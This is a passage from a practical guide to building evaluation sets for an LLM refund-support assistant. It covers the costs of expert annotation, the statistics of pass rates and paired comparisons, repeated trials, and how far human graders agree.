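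A third research project is closer to the shop's in size. To test whether a language model could reliably extract details from papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues first extracted them by hand from 41 papers containing 72 annotation tasks. At least two people filled in 26 fields for each task, discussed their differences, and called in a third person when they couldn't agree. The team estimates that the staff time cost €6,300, or about €88 a task. The papers averaged 17 pages, which explains much of the gap between €88 and the shop's $15.

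They had started with 61 papers and dropped 20 because the annotators couldn't settle how many tasks a paper contained, or because the paper was too complicated. The shop should expect to discard some drafts too. If it discarded a third, the expert would need to write 300 cases to keep 200, which would add $1,500 to the cost.

#### Sets built with or by companies

AlphaEval is also a research benchmark, but its cases come from real work at seven companies. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company, meeting at least once a week and revising the cases three or four times. In each round, they ran leading agents on the cases and checked with the company whether the grading matched what its customers would accept. This produced 94 cases, or about 13 for each month spent with a company, whereas the shop's expert could write 13 refund cases in an afternoon.

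The size of the tasks helps explain the difference. Lu and colleagues estimate that professionals would need 2,420 hours to do all 94, about 26 hours each, and value that labour at $154,000 to $231,000. This is the cost of doing the tasks, and they don't give a cost for building the benchmark.

The need for revision does apply to the shop, and its budget pays for only one pass over each case. If every case needed three more five-minute passes, case writing would cost $6,000 instead of $3,000, and the whole set would cost $11,000.

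The only product team in this group is Bolt's, whose agent builds apps. According to Anthropic, Bolt started on evaluations after its agent was already widely used, and had a working system in three months. The system analyses the generated code, uses other agents to test the finished apps in a browser, and uses model judges for qualities such as whether the agent followed instructions. Anthropic doesn't say how many people worked on it. A single full-time engineer would work about 520 hours over three months. At the shop's rate, that comes to $52,000, or 13 times the shop's engineering budget. Testing an app by opening it and clicking through it takes more work than testing a refund, which usually requires looking up one row in a database.

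| Project | What people did | Reported cost or time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Screened existing exam questions, two reviews each | $48,700 for 78,009 questions | Research benchmark |
| Wang and colleagues | Checked the labels that models couldn't settle | 455 hours; about $2,500 in pay | Research benchmark |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Filled in 26 fields for 72 tasks, at least twice, then reconciled them | About €6,300 in staff time | Research reference set |
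| Lu and colleagues | Defined, wrote and revised 94 cases with seven companies | About a month per company | Research benchmark from commercial work |
| Bolt, as told by Anthropic | Built automatic tests for an agent already in use | Three months | Product |

Research benchmarks tend to be larger than a product needs because they have to cover a whole field and satisfy outside readers. They also leave out much of what a product team pays for, such as connecting the tests to its own order system. Details of how the work was done are therefore more useful to a team than total costs. A team can take the minutes spent on each judgement, the number of people who reviewed each item, and the amount of work discarded, then apply its own wages.

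Expert time might delay the first full set more than engineering does. Zhang and colleagues spread each expert's work over 30 to 60 days because tired annotators make mistakes. At two hours a day, the shop's main expert would need nearly six weeks to do about 58 hours of reading and writing, while the engineer could finish in a week.

### What an expert's hour costs

The documented hourly rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues paid an average of about $5.50 per hour of checking, but that average includes unpaid volunteer hours. The hours in the study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues most plausibly total 160, which would make the rate about €39 an hour for a mix of professors, researchers and students.

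AlphaEval's valuation is more useful for a company. Lu and colleagues took American wages for each occupation, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and added 30% for benefits. Their totals work out to $64 to $95 an hour across work such as software development, recruitment and financial analysis. The shop's $60 falls just below that range, which seems reasonable for a senior member of the support staff. These are the costs of employing somebody, and an outside consultant would normally charge more. The shop would also have to redact its traces, explain its policy and answer the consultant's questions.

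Some products need graders with much rarer expertise. Suppose the assistant answered questions about drug interactions or cross-border tax, and the only people who could grade it charged $500 an hour. The budget for the same number of hours would look like this.

| Work | Expert at $60 an hour | Expert at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading traces and second grading | $1,000 | $8,333 |
| Writing 200 cases | $3,000 | $25,000 |
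| Engineering | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $8,000 | $37,333 |

The expert's rate rises more than eightfold, but the total rises not quite fivefold because the engineer costs the same as before. The best way to save money is now to write fewer cases. Each case costs $125 to write, so cutting the set from 200 cases to 40 would save $20,000, more than half the budget. When the expert's rate was $60 an hour, the same cut saved less than a third of the budget.

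The company could also have a colleague at $60 an hour draft all 200 cases and have the specialist spend three minutes reviewing each one. Case writing would then cost $8,000 instead of $25,000, and the whole set about $20,300. But a busy specialist might approve a plausible draft without noticing what it leaves out. The specialist should probably write the first couple of dozen cases from scratch, and should certainly read the traces, since the drafts can only be as good as the colleague's understanding of what counts as a failure.

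All of these budgets depend on guesses about how long the work takes, and a language model is a poor source for them. Lu and colleagues had a model estimate how long professionals would need for AlphaEval's tasks, then asked practitioners to correct the estimates. The practitioners cut the total for the software tasks from 2,458 hours to 946 and raised the total for a group of clinical tasks from 86 hours to 132. A small timed trial is a cheap way to check the guesses. The shop's expert could read ten traces and write ten cases for $200, and the $500 specialist could do the same for about $1,700. Either trial would be worth the money before the company commits to the full set.

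### Does evaluation really take most of the development time?

In their FAQ entry *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Husain and Shankar report that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on the projects they worked on. This is the best-known figure for how much time evaluation takes. If all of that time were extra work on top of building the product, a team should expect to spend one and a half to four hours testing for every hour of building, which would be alarming.

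The 60–80% figure, however, covers more than building an evaluation set. Husain and Shankar compare evaluation to debugging, which teams rarely budget for separately, and they expect most of the effort to go into looking at data and understanding failures. An engineer who reads 30 conversations to find out why the assistant keeps promising refunds it never issues is doing error analysis, and would have to find the fault even without an evaluation set. Some of the 60–80% is therefore work the team would have done anyway.

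The shop's own numbers support the same reading. Its first set takes about 107 hours. If that were 60–80% of all development, the whole project would take between 133 and 178 hours. That would leave at most 71 hours for the prompt, the order lookup, the policy retrieval and a tool that pays out real money, which is hardly believable. The percentage more plausibly describes months of work in which people keep returning to the traces after each change.

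The figure also comes from evaluation consultants, whom companies are more likely to hire when they already have trouble telling whether their product works. The page doesn't give the number of projects, the hours involved or the method of recording them, and it doesn't compare these projects with similar ones that spent less. The figure is good evidence that experienced practitioners spend a lot of time reading outputs, but a manager shouldn't use it to set a budget.

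The $8,000 budget does have a weakness, though, given Husain and Shankar's emphasis on reading. Only 8 of its 107 hours go to the first reading of traces, while 50 go to writing cases. If the expert were still finding new kinds of failure at the hundredth trace, the shop should move some money from writing cases to reading traces. Another 100 traces would cost $500, the same as 33 cases.

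## How many cases does it take to detect a change?

With the 200 cases in its budget, the shop can reliably detect an improvement of about 6 percentage points if it runs each case once, or about 4 points if it runs each case three times. Detecting smaller improvements takes many more cases. A set of 30 cases is enough only while changes have large effects, as they often do early in development.

### The standard error of a pass rate

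A pass rate is an estimate, because a different 200 cases, equally well chosen, would give a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the one the team would get from an endless supply of similar cases. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 80%, the standard error is 7.3 points with 30 cases and 2.8 points with 200. The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, so a score of 80% on 30 cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 66% to 94%. With 200 cases, the range narrows to between 74% and 86%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. To get it down to 1 point, the shop would need 1,600 cases, which would cost $24,000 to write at $15 each.

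Much of the current advice comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a sample from a much larger population. He recommends reporting the standard error with each score, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions are needed.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts that scores need error bars but argues against the usual formula for sets of fewer than a few hundred cases. In simulations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a product passes every case, because the standard error is then zero. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes only a few lines of code.

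The choice of interval barely matters for a score of 80% on 200 cases. It matters more for a regression set, where perfect scores are common. If the assistant passes all 30 cases in such a set, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%, so the assistant could still be failing one request in ten.

### Why 20 to 50 cases can be enough at first

The arithmetic supports Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 cases and its warning that more mature agents may need larger sets. Suppose a prototype passes 15 of 30 cases, and a rewritten prompt fixes ten of the failures but breaks one case that had passed, raising the total to 24. If the rewrite had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1% of the time.

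The shop's early set of 40 cases is even more sensitive to some repairs. In the invented error analysis, the assistant counted the 30 days from the wrong date in seven of the 100 conversations, and all seven became cases. If an engineer adds the missing sentence to the prompt and the assistant passes all seven, the pass rate on the set rises by 17.5 points. The same repair raises the pass rate among customers by only 7 points. The set exaggerates the gain because half its cases are known failures.

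The assistant fails some cases only by chance and would pass them on a second attempt. Under the assumptions about random variation given below, this is true of one in five of the cases chosen because the assistant failed them once. An engineer who compares a new prompt's results with the original failures will therefore see an improvement even if the prompt has no effect. The old version needs a fresh run on the finished set to provide a fair baseline.

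### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the shop tries a new prompt on its 200 cases and the pass rate rises from 80% to 84%. Both versions ran on the same cases, and a case that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing the verdicts case by case removes most of the variation due to difficulty. If the two versions had run on separate sets of 200 cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, as large as the gain.

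Suppose 180 verdicts stay the same and 20 change, 14 for the better and 6 for the worse. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the 20 changes. If the prompt made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then occur 11.5% of the time, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.115. Most researchers want a p-value below 0.05. A split of 15 to 5 would just meet that threshold, at 0.041.

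The test can give a clear answer on very few cases if most changes go the same way. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one, which gives a p-value of 0.039. The smallest result that can bring the p-value below 0.05 is six fixes with nothing broken, which is a gain of 20 percentage points on 30 cases but only 3 on 200.

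The new prompt may still be better despite the p-value of 0.115, because the set may be too small to show it. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. When the verdict changes on 10% of the 200 cases, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10/200), or about 2.2 points. For 80% power, the real difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 6.3 points. Without pairing, it would have to be about 11 points.

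Pairing saves a lot of cases in practice too. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated that for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, an unpaired comparison would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small to detect with 80% power. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, were also too small to detect at that power.

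Kotawala also warns that sample-size calculators are easy to misuse. In one example, three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 cases instead of the correct 1,028, because the user had applied the correction for pairing to a figure meant for a single model.

The assumption that 10% of verdicts change suits a modest edit to a prompt, but switching to another model will probably change more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For the shop that would be 2.8 points, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more between models.

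### What repeated trials add

Some verdicts change only because the assistant answers differently each time. At a pass rate of 80%, the variance of a single verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Assume that 0.12 of this comes from some cases being harder than others, and 0.04 from variation between trials of the same case. Two runs of an unchanged assistant will then disagree on 8% of verdicts (twice 0.04), or 16 of the 200 cases. Most of the 20 changes in the example above could therefore be random, and an engineer who looks for a reason behind each one will waste a lot of time.

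Real agents vary in the same way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran unchanged coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely word every time, did not remove the variation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

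The alternative is to run each case several times and average the results. This makes a single pass rate only slightly more precise. With three trials per case, the standard error is √((0.12 + 0.04/3)/200), or 2.6 points instead of 2.8, and even unlimited trials would only reduce it to 2.4. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found almost the same limit when they tested 16 models on 99 programming problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% at most, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. They also warn against counting repeats as extra cases. If the shop treated 600 trials of 200 cases as 600 independent cases, it would report a standard error of 1.6 points, which is far too small.

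Repetition helps much more when the team compares two versions. Pairing removes most of the variation between cases, so most of the remaining variation is between trials. In the shop's example, the variance of the difference is 0.10. The trials account for 0.08 of this, 0.04 for each version, and the other 0.02 comes from real differences in the new prompt's effect across cases. With three trials per case, the variance falls to 0.02 + 0.08/3, or about 0.047. The standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.5, so the shop can detect a difference of 4.3 points instead of 6.3.

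Wang found that trials usually add more variation to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, a typical unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be statistically significant. Using both pairing and averaging over trials reduces the gap needed to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller's sample-size formula covers both effects. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of cases is:

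n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here δ is the difference the team wants to detect, and ω² is the variance of the change's true effect across cases (0.02 for the shop). σ_A² and σ_B² are the trial variances of the two versions (0.04 each), and K_A and K_B are their numbers of trials per case. The table shows the formula's results for the refund assistant.

| Difference to detect | Cases needed with one trial each | Cases needed with three trials each |
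|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 150 |
| 3 points | 870 | 410 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 920 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 3,660 |

Whether a 2-point gain is worth the cost of detecting depends on how much money it saves. The cost also depends on who does the grading. Running the 200 cases two more times on both versions produces 800 more outputs. Code can check these for almost nothing, but the expert would charge $4,000 per comparison. To get the same precision from single trials, the shop would need about 230 more cases, which would cost $3,450 to write. The expert would then charge $2,300 per comparison to grade both versions' outputs on them. With expert grading, adding cases would be cheaper in total from the third comparison onwards. These figures leave out any variation that grading mistakes add.

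A team can also be more selective about which cases it repeats. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a case once its result is precise enough. In nine tests on a planned run of 200 cases with ten trials each, the method skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full run. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided a fixed budget of 1,100 outputs between new tasks and repeats, and got intervals that were typically about 30% narrower than with random sampling.

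A team can test some changes on trials it has already recorded, without running new ones. To see what would happen if its software blocked every refund after day 30, the shop can apply that rule to its recorded conversations. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) used this method to compare rules for when a coding agent should stop working. With two runs per task, detecting a 2-point change took 56 to 139 tasks when comparing rules on the same recorded runs, and 1,184 tasks when comparing two agents that ran separately.

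### Measuring consistency with pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also show how consistent a product is. Researchers use two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the product passed *c* of *n* trials of a case, the estimates for that case are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

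C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. A case that the product passed five times out of six has a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of 33%. The team then averages each measure over all the cases. With one trial, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate. With two trials, the refund assistant's pass@2 is 84% and its pass^2 is 76%. The difference is the 8% of verdicts that change from one run to the next.

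The gap can be much wider. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

Pass@k suits a tool whose user can throw away the failures, such as a programmer who runs the tests on several suggestions and keeps one that works. It would be a poor measure for the refund assistant, because a customer who is correctly refused on day 40 can ask again, and a single mistake by the assistant is enough to get the refund. For these cases, the shop should measure pass^k.

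The best models still have trouble with consistency, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. On average, those models would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or give 16 correct answers in a row, an estimated 85.8% of the time.

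Repetition explains little of that drop. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to the same question, the five models still averaged about 95%. Most of the loss came from requiring success on all four variants. The questions are harder for models than ordinary easy ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed during development. The test also involved no tools or long conversations, so it doesn't measure how often a support agent would fail. The results suggest that the shop will learn more about consistency by varying a request slightly than by repeating it word for word. The assistant should pass repeated trials for returns on days 25, 30, 31 and 35 before the shop counts late returns as solved.

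### When cases are related

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but variants of one request are not. If the assistant misapplies the policy on bundles, it may fail every case about a bundle, so five such cases provide less information than five unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

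The effect can be just as large for variants of one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and scored a small model on each set. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when a set contained ten variants of each of ten templates.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the shop's 200 cases consisted of 40 situations with five variants each. The table shows how many independent cases they would equal at correlations from published tests.

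| Where the correlation comes from | ρ | Independent cases that the 200 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of a maths template (Qiu) | 0.74 | 50 |
| Variants of an easy question, leading models (Kelly and colleagues) | About 0.15 | 125 |
| Programming tasks from the same software project (Qiu) | 0.034 | 176 |

The range is so wide that the shop would have to estimate ρ from its own results, which works badly with only a few groups. With ten templates, the 95% intervals Qiu calculated by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better intervals by estimating ρ from earlier results on other problems.

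Related cases can also make the evidence for a difference between versions look stronger than it is. If five of the 14 fixes in the earlier example are variants of one complaint about a cracked lamp, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and the true p-value is higher than 0.115. So the expert's time is usually better spent on a new situation than on a fifth variant of an old one.

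The pairs of returns just inside and just outside the refund window are an exception, because the shop needs both kinds of case to catch wrongful refusals and wrongful refunds. It should report the two kinds separately, since an assistant that refuses every return would get the same overall score on the pairs as one that refunds every return.

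## How far do human graders agree?

Experts often disagree about the same output. Borgohain and Mariathas report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) that physicians grading chatbot replies for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers who marked models' exam answers disagreed on only 5.5%.

Wrong verdicts make improvements harder to detect. Suppose the expert who grades the refund assistant wrongly passes 20% of bad replies and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. A real gain of 6 points in the share of good replies then appears as 4.5 points (6 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.05)), and the shop needs about 1.8 times as many cases to detect it.

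### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The shop has budgeted for a second expert to grade 100 conversations without seeing the first expert's verdicts. The results below use assumed counts.

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| First expert fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of conversations on which the two give the same verdict, here 85%. Some of this is luck, because two people who pass most conversations will often pass the same ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

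kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each expert gave the same number of passes at random. By chance, both would pass a conversation 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.85) and both would fail it 3% of the time (0.20 × 0.15), so p_e is 71%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

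#### Why kappa falls when failures are rare

Suppose the assistant improves and the experts now both pass 84 conversations and both fail one. They still disagree on 15, split 5 and 10 as before. Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance alone would now produce 84%, so kappa drops to 0.04.

Researchers interpret a low kappa in two ways when one label is much more common than the others. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.067 among three experts who checked annotations of 25 traces and found nearly all the annotations correct. The paper treats the low kappa as an artefact of the lopsided labels and adds an adjusted kappa, which for pass/fail grades is twice the raw agreement minus one. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025), which used language models as graders, instead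 takes a low kappa on a rare label as a sign that the graders disagreed about which answers deserved it.

For a team that wants to find failures, the second reading is more useful. The adjusted kappa is 0.70 for both of the shop's tables, even though the experts agree on failures much more often in the first. In that table, both experts failed 10 of the 25 conversations that at least one of them failed. In the second table, both failed only 1 of 16.

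#### What counts as a good kappa?

Fixed thresholds for agreement are conventions. *BLUEX v2* uses a common set of labels in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". Other papers cite a minimum of 0.60, 0.70 or 0.80. None of these thresholds depends on how rare failures are or what the team will do with the grades.

Kappa from a small sample is also imprecise. With 100 conversations, the 95% interval around the shop's 0.48 runs from about 0.26 to 0.71, so agreement could be anywhere from poor to respectable. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 items of emotional support, and the interval for one criterion ran from 0.04 to 0.64.

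A more practical test is whether the disagreement could change a decision. The first expert's pass rate is 80% and the second's is 85%. If the first graded the old prompt and the second graded the new one, the shop would see a 5-point gain even if the new prompt changed nothing. The same person should grade both versions, preferably without knowing which is which.

#### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

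Cohen's kappa works for two graders who have both graded everything. If three support staff share the work and each skips some conversations, the shop needs Krippendorff's alpha, which allows missing grades and any number of graders. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. On a 1-to-5 scale, it can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For the shop's table, alpha is 0.48, the same as kappa.

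Majority agreement is a poor measure of how far graders agree. On a pass/fail question, for example, at least two of three graders will always agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, but alpha was only 0.34.

### How far experts agree in practice

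The HealthBench data, the largest recent test, contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a written criterion. The overall pass rate was 77%, close to the refund assistant's. Most cases had two graders, and the disagreement rate was 22.5%. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, below the shop's 0.48.

The same graders can agree much more on some criteria than on others. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on whether it helped the user see the situation differently, and 0.40 on a third criterion, "Endorse". In *BLUEX v2*, where the reviewers checked answers against a detailed marking scheme, kappa was 0.82.

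Training doesn't always bring graders into close agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution, and their kappa was still between 0.45 and 0.64 after several rounds of calibration. A shop whose experts reach 0.48 on their first attempt is doing about as well as many research teams. It also needs to know how far its experts agree before it tries a model judge, since a judge that disagrees with one expert may agree with the other.

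High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right. Over three rounds of grading in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave different reasons for unanimous scores. They also tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. Two support experts could likewise agree on every verdict because both are impressed by long, polite replies.

### Why graders disagree

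Disagreements have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. The table sorts the shop's 15 disagreements, again using assumed counts.

| Cause | What happened | Count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The second expert overlooked a refund or a discount in the trace | 3 | Shorter sessions, and code checks for amounts and dates |
| Vague rubric | No rule said whether a refusal must mention store credit | 4 | Write the rule |
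| Missing context | The second expert saw the order date but not the delivery date | 5 | Show the delivery date |
| Difference of judgement | The experts disagreed about replies that were correct but curt | 3 | Let one person decide, and record the reason |

The simplest way to find out why two experts disagree is to show each the other's reason. A careless grader will usually change the verdict at once. If both experts can defend their verdicts from the same rubric, the rubric is vague. If one relied on a fact the other never saw, the problem is missing context. If both have all the facts and agree on what the rubric means but still disagree about the reply, more explanation won't help.

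Borgohain and Mariathas investigated which causes of disagreement mattered in HealthBench. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians also barely changed the disagreement rate, so a few harsh or lenient graders were not the main problem.

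Missing information was one of the few features linked to disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as for the clear cases. This is encouraging for product teams, because they can supply missing details, such as a delivery date, more easily than they can settle a medical controversy.

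However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The link may not be entirely causal, because physicians disagreed unusually often, on 30.0% of cases, about whether a reply had properly sought more context, and criteria about seeking context presumably apply most often to messages that lack it.

No physician in the dataset graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be a large share. In an older study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time.

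A team can cheaply measure how consistent its expert is by slipping old outputs into a new batch. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this with five repeated questions. Twenty repeated conversations would cost the shop $100 and give a better estimate.

### One round of grading, discussion and revision

The two experts start by grading alone and writing a short reason for each failure. They should calculate agreement before any discussion, because grades they have already reconciled are weak evidence of whether the rubric works.

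They then discuss the 15 disagreements. At five minutes per disagreement, this costs $150 for the two of them. They should also compare their reasons on a few conversations that both marked as failures, in case those reasons differ.

Next, they rewrite the rubric. They might replace "the reply handles late returns correctly" with "if the parcel arrived 31 to 60 days ago, the reply refuses the refund and offers store credit". The engineer adds the delivery date to the grading screen. For curt replies, the experts might agree that brevity is acceptable but blaming the customer is not, and add an example of each.

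If the experts had used the new rubric and seen the delivery dates from the start, nine of the 15 disagreements would have disappeared. Agreement would have been 94% and kappa 0.83. But this estimate is too optimistic, because the experts wrote the new rules to settle those conversations. They need to grade new ones independently, which would cost $500 in total for 50 conversations. That is too few to measure kappa precisely, but enough to show whether the experts still disagree about store credit.

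Some disagreements will remain even after discussion. Kunilovskaya and colleagues held pilot rounds and long group discussions before their main annotation, and gave annotators closed lists of answers with definitions and examples. Agreement between human annotators still reached an alpha of only 0.585. A shop with two experts could ask the head of support to decide the cases they still disagree on after discussion. If that person can't decide a case either, the team should remove it from the set or rewrite it.

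### Pass/fail or a scale from 1 to 5?

Husain and Shankar recommend pass/fail grades. They argue that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and tend to choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision. To track gradual progress, they suggest splitting a quality into separate checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer.

Few studies directly compare agreement on pass/fail and multi-level grading. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people graded 25 answers on a five-level rubric and agreed on 68% of them. Merging the five levels into two raised agreement to 84%, but merging can never lower raw agreement, since people who chose the same level still agree afterwards. Kappa is a fairer comparison. It was 0.68 for two levels, while for five levels the paper gives 0.54 in one place and 0.45 in another. Kappa was therefore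 higher for pass/fail on either figure, though 25 answers are too few to establish much.

Pass/fail grades don't guarantee agreement either, because the criteria can still be vague. Graders in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) marked students' answers to economics tasks against true-or-false criteria, including whether the argumentation was adequate. Alpha ranged from 0.17 to 0.63.

Husain and Shankar also say that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. This is true if graders use the scale inconsistently, but if they use it consistently, pass/fail will usually need more cases because it discards information. A scale can also record severity, while under pass/fail a missing offer of store credit and a wrong $80 refund count as equally bad.

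Separate pass/fail checks solve most of this problem for the refund assistant. There can be one each for the refund, the reason given, the offer of store credit and the tone. The shop can then decide how much each failure matters, and the expert doesn't have to combine all four into one number.

### Criteria drift

People change a rubric as they grade, as well as when they discuss it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this effect criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They asked nine practitioners who had deployed language models to build checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria and asked for thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

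Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most of them were. One of these two also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

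The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it doesn't show how common or how large the drift is. It was small and used one main task, and no one was asked to regrade the same outputs blind. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not have settled the criteria, but they didn't test this.

The proper-noun example also shows that drift can be harmful. A rubric improves when the expert learns that customers need to hear about store credit, but making store credit optional because the assistant keeps forgetting it lowers the standard to fit the product. Before accepting a change, the expert should be able to justify it by what customers need, without mentioning how often the assistant gets it right.

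#### Later tests

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for three requests, then read three model answers to each request and revised the criteria. The criteria again drifted. After reading the answers, participants wrote criteria about features that the answers happened to contain, and the different groups' criteria became more alike.

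Some change was likely because people were asked to refine or add criteria in the second phase. More surprisingly, experts wrote specific criteria in the first phase, when they had seen only the request. One dietitian specified cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar, and others set acceptable calorie deficits. Experts can therefore write many good criteria in advance when their field has firm rules, as the shop can from its refund policy.

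A grader's ratings can also change without any new rubric. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically 23 days apart, without telling them that it would reappear. The two ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. On the ten-point scale, one person's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded noise. The average rating barely moved and the weight researchers gave to different qualities stayed stable, which suggests that the individual changes were mostly noise rather than a shift in standards.

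Research ideas are much harder to judge than refunds, so the shop's expert should do better than people grading research ideas. Still, if the rubric changes halfway through a set, the expert should regrade the earlier outputs that the change affects. Otherwise, a stricter rubric will lower the later scores and make it seem that the assistant got worse.

### One expert or several?

Husain and Shankar recommend making one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final judge of quality. This is quick, gives engineers one standard to work towards, and avoids meetings to settle whether a reply is too curt. A small company may have only one person who knows the policy well enough to judge.

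Using a single expert removes visible disagreement but leaves that expert's errors unmeasured. If the shop's only expert believed that the 30 days ran from the order date, every late-return case would have the wrong expected answer. The pass rate would then rise as the engineer taught the assistant to refuse customers who were owed a refund.

In the HealthBench results, physicians differed little in overall leniency, so one typical physician might estimate a pass rate about as well as another. But they often disagreed about individual cases, which matters more when an engineer is deciding what to fix or a team is collecting examples for a model judge.

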